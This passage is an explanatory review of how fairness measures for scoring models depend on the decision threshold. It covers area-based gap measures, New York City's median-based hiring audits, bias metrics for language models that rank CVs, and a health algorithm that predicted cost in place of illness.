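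They propose a separate measure, MCDP, which is the largest gap at any threshold. Unlike ABCC, it doesn't change if someone stretches or compresses the scale of the scores. But it can depend on a cluster of people with nearly the same score. In one of their datasets, a gap of 0.118 came from a cluster of predictions around 0.02. They therefore also define a version that replaces the gap at each threshold with the smallest gap within a set distance of that threshold, so a gap counts only if it persists over a range of thresholds.

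The right measure depends on how an organisation will use the model. A company that runs many campaigns with different thresholds may care most about the average gap between groups. A college that will set one threshold next spring but can't yet predict it needs to know how large the gap could be.

### Does a larger region make a model less fair?

De Vos and colleagues tested regions that started at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. In models trained without a fairness penalty, measured unfairness rose as the region grew, which they attribute to the region containing more predictions.

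For any fixed model, extending the region can't lower ABPC_τ or ABCC_τ, because both add up quantities that are never negative. The experiment's other result, that unfairness at a given τ rose as the researchers relabelled more customers, does not follow from the definitions, so it is evidence about the models.

The unequal-risk example shows how much the verdict depends on the measure. The scores are the same in every row.

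| Decision region | ABPC_τ | ABCC_τ | Average gap | Largest gap | Selection ratio at τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

Starting the region at 0.5 instead of 0 halves ABCC_τ, but only because the region is half as wide. The average gap stays at 0.167. Starting it at 0.8 reduces ABCC_τ to about a tenth of its original value and the average gap to about half. But measured by the selection ratio, the disparity is greater at higher thresholds. The ratio is highest at τ, so if the threshold is always at least 0.8, B's members are selected at most a fifth as often as A's.

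A smaller region can have a larger average gap. Raising τ from 0 to 0.25 increases the average from 0.167 to 0.188, because nearly everyone in both groups passes at most of the excluded thresholds.

ABCC_τ is therefore suitable for comparing models over the same range of thresholds, but not for comparing different ranges. A company that raised its lowest threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 could report that unfairness had fallen by 79% without changing the model. Dividing by the width of the range removes part of this distortion, and reporting both groups' selection rates at each end of the range would show the falling ratio between them.

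### Who decides the region

The measure depends on τ, which the organisation under scrutiny usually chooses. De Vos and colleagues defend the restriction partly on legal grounds, arguing that EU law does not require fairness across all possible outputs of a model. They add that someone whose score is outside the actionable range gets the same decision whether or not the model is fair there. That holds only while the organisation keeps its threshold within this range. If a larger budget pushes the threshold below τ, the organisation will be using the model at thresholds where nobody has checked the gap between groups.

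A narrow region can also miss a disparity at nearby thresholds. In the unequal-information example, the average gap is 0.025 for thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55, but 0.225 for thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8. Both regions have the same width, and an organisation that wanted to report a small gap would choose the first.

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) uses the term "fairness hacking" for choosing an evaluation that makes a model look fair. The researchers built 61,440 versions of a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance, each with a different combination of design choices. They measured the largest difference in true or false positive rates between racial groups. The choice of cutoff (0.5, or the lowest 10% or 25% of scores) explained 8% of the variation in this measure by itself, and its interaction with the method of splitting the data into training and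 test sets explained another 31%. The 10% cutoff gave the least fair models with one splitting method and the fairest with the others, on average.

The researchers then varied only the evaluation, by changing which groups they compared and which people they included. For 95% of the models, this moved the measure by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the racial groups were tiny, so chance probably accounts for part of these swings. The study didn't vary the decision region, but choosing the region is also part of the evaluation. An organisation can guard against abuse by fixing the region before looking at the results.

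*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes how doctors could choose a range of thresholds. The lower limit is the point below which a treatment's harms outweigh any realistic benefit. The upper limit is the point above which no patient would demand so much certainty before acting. For example, some women take the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer. Guidelines and researchers recommend it above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, so the paper evaluates models at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%.

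They measured prediction quality, not gaps between groups, but their results show how much the limits of the range can matter. One of their four models, tuned for a threshold of 2%, had the worst average loss over the whole range but the best between 1.66% and 3%. Moderate changes to the limits did not change that ranking.

### Upper limits and likely thresholds

De Vos and colleagues' region always extends to 1. For tamoxifen, a region from 1.66% to 100% would consist almost entirely of thresholds no doctor would use. The upper end also dilutes the average, because gaps must be small where almost nobody passes. An organisation can instead set an upper limit, b, and calculate

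1/(b − τ) × ∫_τᵇ |G(t)| dt.

When the threshold depends on how many people an organisation can serve, its budget determines the lowest and highest thresholds to consider. In the unequal-risk example, an organisation that expects to serve between 10% and 50% of people will have a threshold between 0.38 and 0.83. The average gap over that range is 0.22, compared with 0.18 over the range from 0.38 to 1.

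Very low thresholds cause the same dilution when almost everyone passes. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a fairness audit at a threshold of 0.5 and repeats it at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, retraining the model each time. At the extremes, some models gave nearly everyone the same result, which made their measured unfairness trivially low, so the researchers disregarded those thresholds.

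Averaging evenly treats every threshold in the region as equally likely. An organisation that knows better can weight them:

∫ w(t) |G(t)| dt,

where w(t) is the probability density of the threshold it will use. Flores and colleagues prefer even weights between two limits. The usual alternative is a bell-shaped or skewed curve from the Beta family, and they argue that practitioners can't easily justify how spread out it should be.

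Past decisions can supply weights without such a curve. Suppose the phone company's customers fit the unequal-information example, and ten of its last twelve campaigns used a threshold of 0.5 while two used 0.75. The average gap over the twelve campaigns is 0.04. It would be 0.125 with even weights on all thresholds from 0.5 to 0.75. The 0.04 average describes the company's record better, but in the two campaigns at 0.75, a quarter of A's customers got an offer and none of B's did.

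A weighted average of absolute gaps also doesn't show which group is ahead. If the company used thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two groups in this example would get the same number of offers per person over time, because B's lead at low thresholds would cancel A's lead at high ones. The average absolute gap would still be 0.125. It therefore helps to report the signed average too. Whether the cancellation makes up for the gaps depends on whether the same customers are present for every campaign and the offers are worth the same.

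### Error rates over a range

ABCC_τ measures differences in selection rates only. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) extends the whole-range approach to a wider class of fairness measures. In the unequal-risk example, the average gap over thresholds from 0.5 to 1 is 0.17 in selection rates, 0.23 in true positive rates and 0.05 in false positive rates. An organisation could have a small ABCC_τ and still miss a much larger share of the people with the outcome in one group than in another.

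ABROCA, a related measure from education research, is the area between two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It compares the groups' true positive rates at equal false positive rates, which usually occur at different thresholds. In the unequal-risk example, ABROCA is only 0.03, although the true positive rates at a shared threshold differ by 0.17 on average. A low ABROCA is therefore weak evidence that a shared threshold will produce similar error rates for the two groups.

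All of these areas are biased upwards in small samples, because chance differences count as positive whichever group they favor. If two groups of 100 people each have scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, ABCC will average about 0.04, although its true value is 0. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' answers, accounts for this by shuffling the group labels 200 times and checking how often the shuffled data produce an ABROCA as large as the real one. The same test would work for ABCC_τ.

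### How widely researchers use these measures

ABCC is now a regular measure in research on fair machine learning. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for comparing training methods, includes it, and *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists it among its measures. *FairSplit* (2026) builds on the benchmark's code and reports ABCC and MCDP alongside demographic parity at a threshold of 0.5. It doesn't use ABPC, and it calculates ABCC over the whole range from 0 to 1 rather than over a decision region. These papers don't show whether banks or employment services use such measures.

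Evaluating predictions at a single threshold is still the norm in machine learning more broadly. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the performance measures in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no predictions used accuracy, which depends on one threshold. Fewer than 15% used measures that average over all thresholds. The survey didn't cover measures of group disparity.

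## Bias tests that ignore the threshold in use: hiring audits and language models

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to test for group disparities in automated tools that help them decide whom to hire or promote. If a tool scores applicants, the test uses only one threshold, the median score. Since July 2023, an employer may use any tool the law covers only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

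### The median test

Under the rules New York City adopted in 2023, the auditor's calculation depends on whether a tool selects applicants or only scores them. If the tool selects who moves on to the next stage, the auditor divides each group's actual selection rate by the highest group's rate. This ratio reflects whatever threshold the tool applied. If the tool only scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest one. In both cases, the auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

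The rules include a worked example in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". It scores 50 of the 92 men and 34 of the 76 women above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82. The ratio for white applicants is 0.58, because 37.5% of them score above the median, compared with 64.2% of Hispanic applicants. That is far below four-fifths, but the law sets no minimum. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers don't have to act on the result under the city's guidance.

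Half of any sample scores above the median (apart from ties), so the test gives the selection ratio at 50% capacity. In the unequal-information example, the median is 0.5 and half of each group scores above it, so the ratio is 1.0, but an employer with room for 10% of applicants would take nobody from group B. In the unequal-risk example, the median is 0.38, and 61.8% of A and 38.2% of B score above it. That gives a ratio of 0.62, compared with 0.17 at 10% capacity.

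The ratio also falls in less contrived cases. Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread and averages 0.28 standard deviations apart. About 55.6% of one group and 44.4% of the other score above the median, so the ratio just reaches 0.8 at that threshold. It drops to 0.61 when only the top 10% are selected and to 0.47 when only the top 1% are.

A threshold near the median is sometimes realistic. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the hiring software of pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. The software recommended 58% of the applicants for the average position. For a first screen like that, the median test comes close to the threshold in use. But the average position drew 2,404 applications, and 58% of those is about 1,400 people, far more than most employers would interview. If the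 employer then uses the scores to choose among them, the threshold for an interview is much higher.

### Testing every capacity

The city first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then replaced that with the median test. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither version can detect bias reliably. In one of their examples, two groups' scores have the same average, 50, and both of the city's measures return 1 however much the spreads differ. If the standard deviations were 6 and 14, an employer with room for 10% of applicants would select about 18% of the group with the wider spread and less than 2% of the other.

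They propose two replacements, both based on the selection ratio at every capacity from 0 to 100%. The first is the average ratio over all capacities. The second is the share of capacities at which the ratio is at least 0.8, which is the chance of passing the four-fifths rule if every capacity is equally likely. They provisionally suggest 0.8 as the pass mark for both.

| Measure for group B | Unequal-risk example | Unequal-information example |
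| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of average scores (first proposal) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Ratio at the median (final rule) | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average ratio over all capacities | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Share of capacities with a ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Actual ratio at 10% capacity | 0.17 | 0 |

The first row has little to do with selection. With calibrated scores, it is simply the ratio of the groups' base rates.

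Both replacements show the disparity that the city's two measures miss in the unequal-information example. But they still give equal weight to an employer taking 10% of applicants and one taking 90%. Filippi and colleagues therefore allow more weight on the capacities an employer is likely to have, though they use even weights in their own tests. If the employer expected to take between 5% and 20% of applicants, the average ratio for B in the same example would be 0.09 instead of 0.73.

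Filippi and colleagues also tested the measures on 77,460 real candidates whom a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100 with ten models. For each model, they compared the ratios at the median with the ratios at 50, the company's threshold, once by gender and once by ethnicity. In four of these 20 comparisons, the model passed the four-fifths rule at one threshold and failed it at the other.

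| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The median test missed a disparity in three of the four cases and falsely indicated one in the other. Two of the median ratios were so close to 0.8 that the result could easily have been different. The other two cases are clearer, since the ratio fell by more than a tenth between the median and the threshold in use. In the remaining 16 comparisons, the median test gave the right result for this company, whose threshold was in the middle of the scale. The data don't show how well the test would work for an employer that takes only the top few percent.

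Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, so they had a commercial interest in which measure the law prescribes. Their simplest recommendation, which requires no new measure, is to test the tool at the threshold the employer will use, if that threshold is known.

### One audit for many employers

The law makes that advice hard to follow, because one audit can serve many employers. In *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, McCormack and Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union describe a tool that scores CVs from 1 to 10. One employer might interview anybody who scores over five and another only those who score nine or above, and both could rely on the same audit. If these employers used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the unequal-information example, the first would select the two groups at equal rates and the second would select nobody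 from B. The median test would give both employers a ratio of 1.0.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers, which can hide a disparity even when the audit uses actual selections. Suppose two employers each get the same number of applicants with the scores in the unequal-information example. One sets its threshold at 0.25 and selects 75% of A and all of B. The other sets it at 0.75 and selects 25% of A and none of B. In the pooled data, each group's selection rate is 50%, so the audit shows parity even though both employers fail the four-fifths rule.

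The pymetrics data show how much pooling results across positions can hide. They cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Bommasani and colleagues applied the company's standard threshold of 0.5 throughout. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and every other racial group also passed the four-fifths rule.

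When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a difference that was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and they received 15% of applications. In the failing positions, recommending these groups at the same rate as the most selected group would have added 11,513 recommended applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

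These differences between positions come from different models and applicants, because the threshold was the same for every position. In practice, some clients divided the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others sorted everyone into five tiers. Bommasani and colleagues focus on rejections, which the finer tiers don't affect. Finding out who gets interviews at an employer that calls only the top tier would require repeating the analysis at that employer's higher threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and note that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled and separate ratios.

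### What the published audits report

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

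The 53% is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. A single audit can report more than 20 ratios, many of them for small groups, and each additional ratio makes it more likely that at least one is low. In an earlier set of 13 reports, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being low, 56% of audits with 20 ratios would include at least one low ratio. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither count accounts for statistical significance.

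The figure could also understate the disparities that applicants face. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic threshold, because employers set their own thresholds to decide who moves forward. They recommend that auditors measure disparities across the full distribution of scores and disclose the thresholds employers use. Some reports already gave results for the same tool and data at several thresholds. The groups' selection rates sometimes changed with the threshold and sometimes stayed the same, which Gerchick and colleagues couldn't explain.

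In many reports, it was unclear how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. About 16% of reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so the ratios between groups can differ from 1 only by chance.

Missing demographic data are a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. McCormack and Schwarz cite an audit that calculated ratios by race for 10 million applications and left out almost 40 million others because the applicants' race was unknown. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules forbid auditors from filling these gaps by inferring race or sex from other information.

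Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants with missing demographic data could change each ratio. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8, and there are 20 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 are women, the men's rate stays at 50%, while the women's rate could be anywhere from 33% (40/120, if none of the 20 was selected) to 50% (60/120, if all were). The true ratio would then be between 0.67 and 1.

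This calculation puts the lower limit below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios in the published audits. It assumes the worst case for each group in turn, which Gerchick and colleagues recognize is unlikely. If they instead assume that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share drops to 28%. Better demographic records would narrow these ranges, but the audits of scoring tools would still compare groups at the median score.

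### Enforcement

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes how student researchers checked the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in the city and found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants. An employer without an audit may still be complying, because it has wide discretion to decide whether its software falls under the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action it had taken when they wrote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

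Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, give the details. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found almost no violations, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones in the same group. Most of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, and it did not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, one of the two firms that audited the most tools in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.)

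The department has since taken a tougher line. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The city also enacted Local Law 25 of 2026, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study concerns the city's own civil service, according to a summary of the bill, New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 1066* (2024).

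Stricter enforcement alone would produce more audits, and probably more careful ones, but they still wouldn't be informative about employers with few places. An auditor who follows the rule for scoring tools exactly will still report the ratio at 50% capacity.

### Language models that rank applicants

Bias tests for language models have a similar problem. They usually compare the scores a model gives to different groups, whereas an employer uses those scores to fill a fixed number of places. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) tested whether the usual measures predict who gets the places.

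The researchers gave two tasks to ten openly available models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. In the first, the models judged whether candidates were suitable for a job. The researchers took four real job listings and had GPT-3.5 write six CVs for each, varying the candidate's qualifications and name, among other things. The names indicated women and men who were white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Each pool had eight candidates, one for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The researchers ranked them by the model's score and selected the top one or two, a capacity of 12.5% or 25%. After many rounds, they compared each group's selection rate with that of white men.

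In the second task, the models graded English essays from 1 to 5. The writers were native speakers and learners from ten countries, and the researchers compared each group of learners with the native speakers.

Cyberey and colleagues then calculated four measures of bias from the scores for every model, group and job or essay topic, and correlated them with the gaps in who was selected. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure predicts the gap perfectly, and 0 that the two have no linear relationship.

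The first measure is the difference between the groups' average scores. The second, earth mover's distance, is the same as ABCC, the area between the groups' cumulative distribution curves. The third, Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ in shape or position.

The fourth is rank-biserial correlation, which Cyberey and colleagues recommend. To calculate it, pair every member of group A with every member of group B, and subtract the share of pairs in which B has the higher score from the share in which A does:

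RB = P(A scores higher) − P(B scores higher).

RB ranges from −1 to 1. The ten customers in the first example form 25 pairs. The member from A has the higher score in 17 pairs, the member from B has the higher score in 6, and the other two are ties, so RB is (17 − 6)/25, or 0.44.

| Correlation with the real gap | CVs: selection rate | CVs: true positive rate | Essays: selection rate | Essays: true positive rate |
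| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in average scores | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For the essays, all four measures predicted the gap in selection rates reasonably well. For the CVs, the difference in average scores and the earth mover's distance were practically useless, while rank-biserial correlation did almost as well as it had for the essays. The earth mover's distance result is also a reason for caution about using ABCC over the whole range of scores when there are few places.

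### Why averages fail when scores are bunched

Cyberey and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how the scores were distributed. The essay scores were fairly symmetrical, while the CV scores were bunched towards the top of the scale, with a long tail of much lower ones.

The difference in average scores between two groups equals the gap in their selection rates, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If most candidates score above 0.9, nearly everyone passes at nine-tenths of those thresholds. The average gap then depends mostly on a few candidates with very low scores, who have no chance of being selected.

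Suppose one model scores every CV 0.98 if it has a man's name and 0.97 if it has a woman's. The average scores differ by only 0.01, but an employer who ranks candidates by score will take all the men before any of the women. A second model scores strong CVs without regard to the name, but gives weak ones 0.5 under a man's name and 0.1 under a woman's. If half of the CVs are weak, the average scores differ by 0.2, but an employer who uses this model to fill places for fewer than half of the candidates will select women and men equally.

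An employer choosing by average scores would pick the first model, which is much worse for women. Rank-biserial correlation is 1 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, so it ranks them correctly. Cyberey and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in their data when they ranked the ten models by bias. The usual measures often rated models with larger selection gaps as less biased than models with smaller ones. The ranking by rank-biserial correlation scored at least 0.95 on both tasks, where 1 is a perfect match with the true ranking.

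The usual measures were also inaccurate for particular groups. For the CVs, all of them except rank-biserial correlation underestimated the disadvantage of white women. The difference in average scores overestimated the disadvantage of Hispanic men, and Jensen–Shannon divergence underestimated it.

The ten models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far less capable than current ones, so the sizes of these gaps are poor evidence of how an employer's software would treat applicants today. Any model whose CV scores are bunched near the top would cause the same problem, because how the measures relate to the gaps depends on the distribution of the scores.

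An older method, the correspondence audit, measures disparities at the threshold in use without requiring the tester to know it. Researchers answer real job advertisements with matched applications that differ only in a sign of sex or race, such as the name, and compare how many callbacks each group gets. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces this method from a 2004 study of white- and Black-sounding names to recent tests of CV screening by language models. It reports that in 2024 Wilson and Caliskan found many of the same gender and race disparities in these systems as others had found in earlier hiring algorithms. If researchers apply the method to a model's scores instead of an employer's callbacks, they have to choose a threshold.

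### What rank-biserial correlation misses

Rank-biserial correlation is also an average over thresholds, though a better one for this purpose. Draw a person at random from the two groups combined and set the threshold at that person's score. Every capacity from 0 to 100% is then equally likely. When the groups are the same size, a member of A has the higher score in half of the comparisons within A and in a share P(A scores higher) of the comparisons with B, and the same reasoning applies to B. The average selection gap is therefore

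½ [½ + P(A scores higher)] − ½ [½ + P(B scores higher)] = RB/2.

So RB is twice the selection gap averaged evenly over all capacities, and the result also holds for groups of different sizes. Stretching or compressing the scale of the scores doesn't change it, because only the order of the candidates counts. That is why it coped with the bunched CV scores. (It is also a rescaled version of the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, with group membership in place of the outcome.)

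But in the unequal-information example, rank-biserial correlation is exactly zero because B's lead at high capacities cancels A's lead at low ones. It therefore misses the disparity, as New York's median test does. Earth mover's distance, which did so badly on the CVs, detects the disparity because it counts a gap in either direction as positive.

In the unequal-risk example, the member of group A has the higher score in two-thirds of the pairs, so RB is 0.33. RB stays the same whether the employer selects half of the applicants or one in a hundred, but B's selection rate drops from 62% of A's to 2% of A's.

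Rank-biserial correlation should work well when one group's scores are simply higher than the other's, since the same group then has the higher selection rate at every capacity. It can fail when the groups' scores differ in spread. The high correlations in Cyberey and colleagues' tests suggest that differences in spread did not dominate there. This is plausible for the CVs because changing the name doesn't change how informative the rest of the CV is. Real applicants' records may be less informative for one group than another, for example if one group has shorter work histories.

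An auditor who knows roughly how many people an employer will select can average the selection gap over only that range of capacities. In the unequal-information example, the average gap over all capacities is zero, but over capacities from 5% to 20% it is 0.20 in favor of group A.

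## Errors in the scores close to the threshold

Measuring the selection gap at the right capacity shows who gets the places, but not whether the scores are accurate. Suppose that, among people with a score of 0.5, 50% in group A and 70% in group B have the outcome. If higher scores mean higher risk in both groups, an organisation that selects everyone with a score above 0.5 in effect applies a risk threshold of 0.5 to A and 0.7 to B. It selects someone in A with a risk of 0.6 and turns down someone in B with the same risk. If both groups have the same true risks, spread evenly from 0 to 1, it selects 50% of A and 30% of B.

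Scores with errors near the threshold are locally miscalibrated, meaning that they don't match the share of people there who have the outcome. Errors elsewhere on the scale matter much less. For example, two models could make different mistakes about the same 1,000 people in B, whose risks are again spread evenly.

| Error in B's scores, threshold 0.5 | People affected | Average error over all of B | People who lose a place |
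| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 too low for risks above 0.8 | 200 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.04 too low for risks from 0.5 to 0.54 | 40 | 0.0016 | 40 |

Averaged over the whole scale, the first model's calibration error is almost 20 times as large as the second's, but only the second model's errors change any decisions.

The second model's error also affects the selection gap more than the organisation's results. A threshold of 0.5 implies that a wrong selection does as much harm as a right one does good, so selecting somebody with a risk of 0.52 gains only 0.04 of a right selection on average. If the model misses all 40 people, the organisation loses the equivalent of 1.6 right selections out of a net gain of 250 from group B, or 0.6%. The gap grows in proportion to the error and the loss grows with its square, so doubling the error would exclude 80 people and quadruple the loss. An organisation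 that monitors only its total gain can therefore overlook a small error that opens a gap of four percentage points.

### The same scores with different meanings

The organisation can't detect local miscalibration from the scores alone. In the unequal-information example, B's scores run only from 0.25 to 0.75 because the organisation knows little about the group. If it knew as much about B as about A, but the model wrongly moved every score in B halfway towards 0.5, B's scores would have exactly the same distribution, and their average would still match the base rate. With a threshold of 0.7, the organisation would select 30% of A and 10% of B in both cases.

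The difference appears only in the outcomes. In the original example, a score of 0.7 in B means a risk of 0.7, and 72.5% of the people selected from B have the outcome. With the faulty model, the same score means a risk of 0.9, and 95% of those selected from B have it. Correcting the faulty scores would close the gap, but the scores in the original example are already correct, so the organisation would need better information.

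Correcting scores for a whole population can leave the scores of a group within it wrong. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* gives the example of SCORE2, a European tool for predicting heart disease. Its developers divided Europe into four regions and calibrated the tool to the average risk in each, but in analyses in the Netherlands it performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and those of non-Dutch origin.

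In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) propose ways to correct scores for use in a particular decision. One of their methods gives more weight to calibration at or near the threshold than elsewhere. The corrected scores may be less accurate far from the threshold, which matters only if the threshold is later changed.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

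Scores that are calibrated for the outcome they predict can still be miscalibrated for the outcome that matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found this in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programs, which give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm scored patients from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrollment. Those above the 55th were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether the program would help them.

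Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 26% more chronic illnesses on average, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, one researcher's business school. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

This happened because the algorithm predicted medical costs, about equally well for both groups. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces the figures. Patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 if they were Black and $4,995 if they were white. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less because they received less care. The threshold at the 97th percentile therefore corresponded to similar costs for both groups, but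 Black patients generally had to be sicker than white patients to reach it.

An audit of selection rates would have indicated a disparity in the wrong direction. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so about 12% were Black. Among the patients who qualified automatically, 17.7% were Black. The algorithm therefore selected Black patients at about one and a half times the rate of white patients, which would have counted as a disparity against white patients under the four-fifths rule.

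To estimate how many places the bias affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps across the threshold. They replaced a white patient above it with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally healthy in both groups. At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%, so about 29 of every 100 places went from white to Black patients. The shift could be this large because 32 times as many patients are below the 97th percentile as above it, and even a small proportion of them can fill a large share of the places.

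The 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better model would do. The simulation uses the number of conditions each patient actually had, whereas a model has to predict illness from incomplete records. The simulation also measures need by that number, although the patients with the most conditions aren't necessarily the ones the program would help most.

### What developers changed

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. As Autor recounts, Black patients in these data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then had the model predict an index that combined health and cost, keeping its inputs and training procedure the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

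Changing the outcome that a model predicted made its scores only a little less useful for other purposes. The researchers trained three models of their own, one each to predict total costs, avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and flare-ups of chronic conditions. Patients whom the cost model scored above the 97th percentile accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the model that did worst on this measure. The three models differed less on the other outcomes.

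PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the product in the study as Impact Pro, which the health services company Optum sells. New York's regulators told Optum to stop using it or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In 2020 a competitor, the consulting firm Milliman, tested its own risk scores for the same kind of bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* later examined how the choice of risk factors affects which patients are selected for care management. None of these sources establishes which outcome the products on sale today predict, so a hospital that buys a risk score still has to ask what it predicts.

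### Net benefit and fairness constraints in heart disease

Care management programs have limited places, but doctors can prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to everyone who would benefit. American guidelines from 2019 based treatment on a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, with thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. Foryciarz and colleagues (2021) explain that the expected benefits of treatment outweighed the harms above 7.5%.

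Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested whether training models to treat groups more equally would lead to better decisions at these thresholds. They used insurance claims from 2007 to 2019 for patients aged 40 to 75 at the start with no history of statin use or cardiovascular disease. They compared a standard model, trained on everyone together, with separate models for each group and two kinds of fairness training. One penalised differences in predictive performance between groups, and the other was designed to improve performance for the worst-served group. In a second experiment, they penalised differences in error rates.

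Their yardstick was net benefit, which counts correct selections and subtracts wrong ones at the rate of exchange the threshold implies:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N people. A threshold of 7.5% implies that treating one person who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke is worth about 12 unnecessary treatments, since 0.925/0.075 is 12.3. At 20%, it is worth four.

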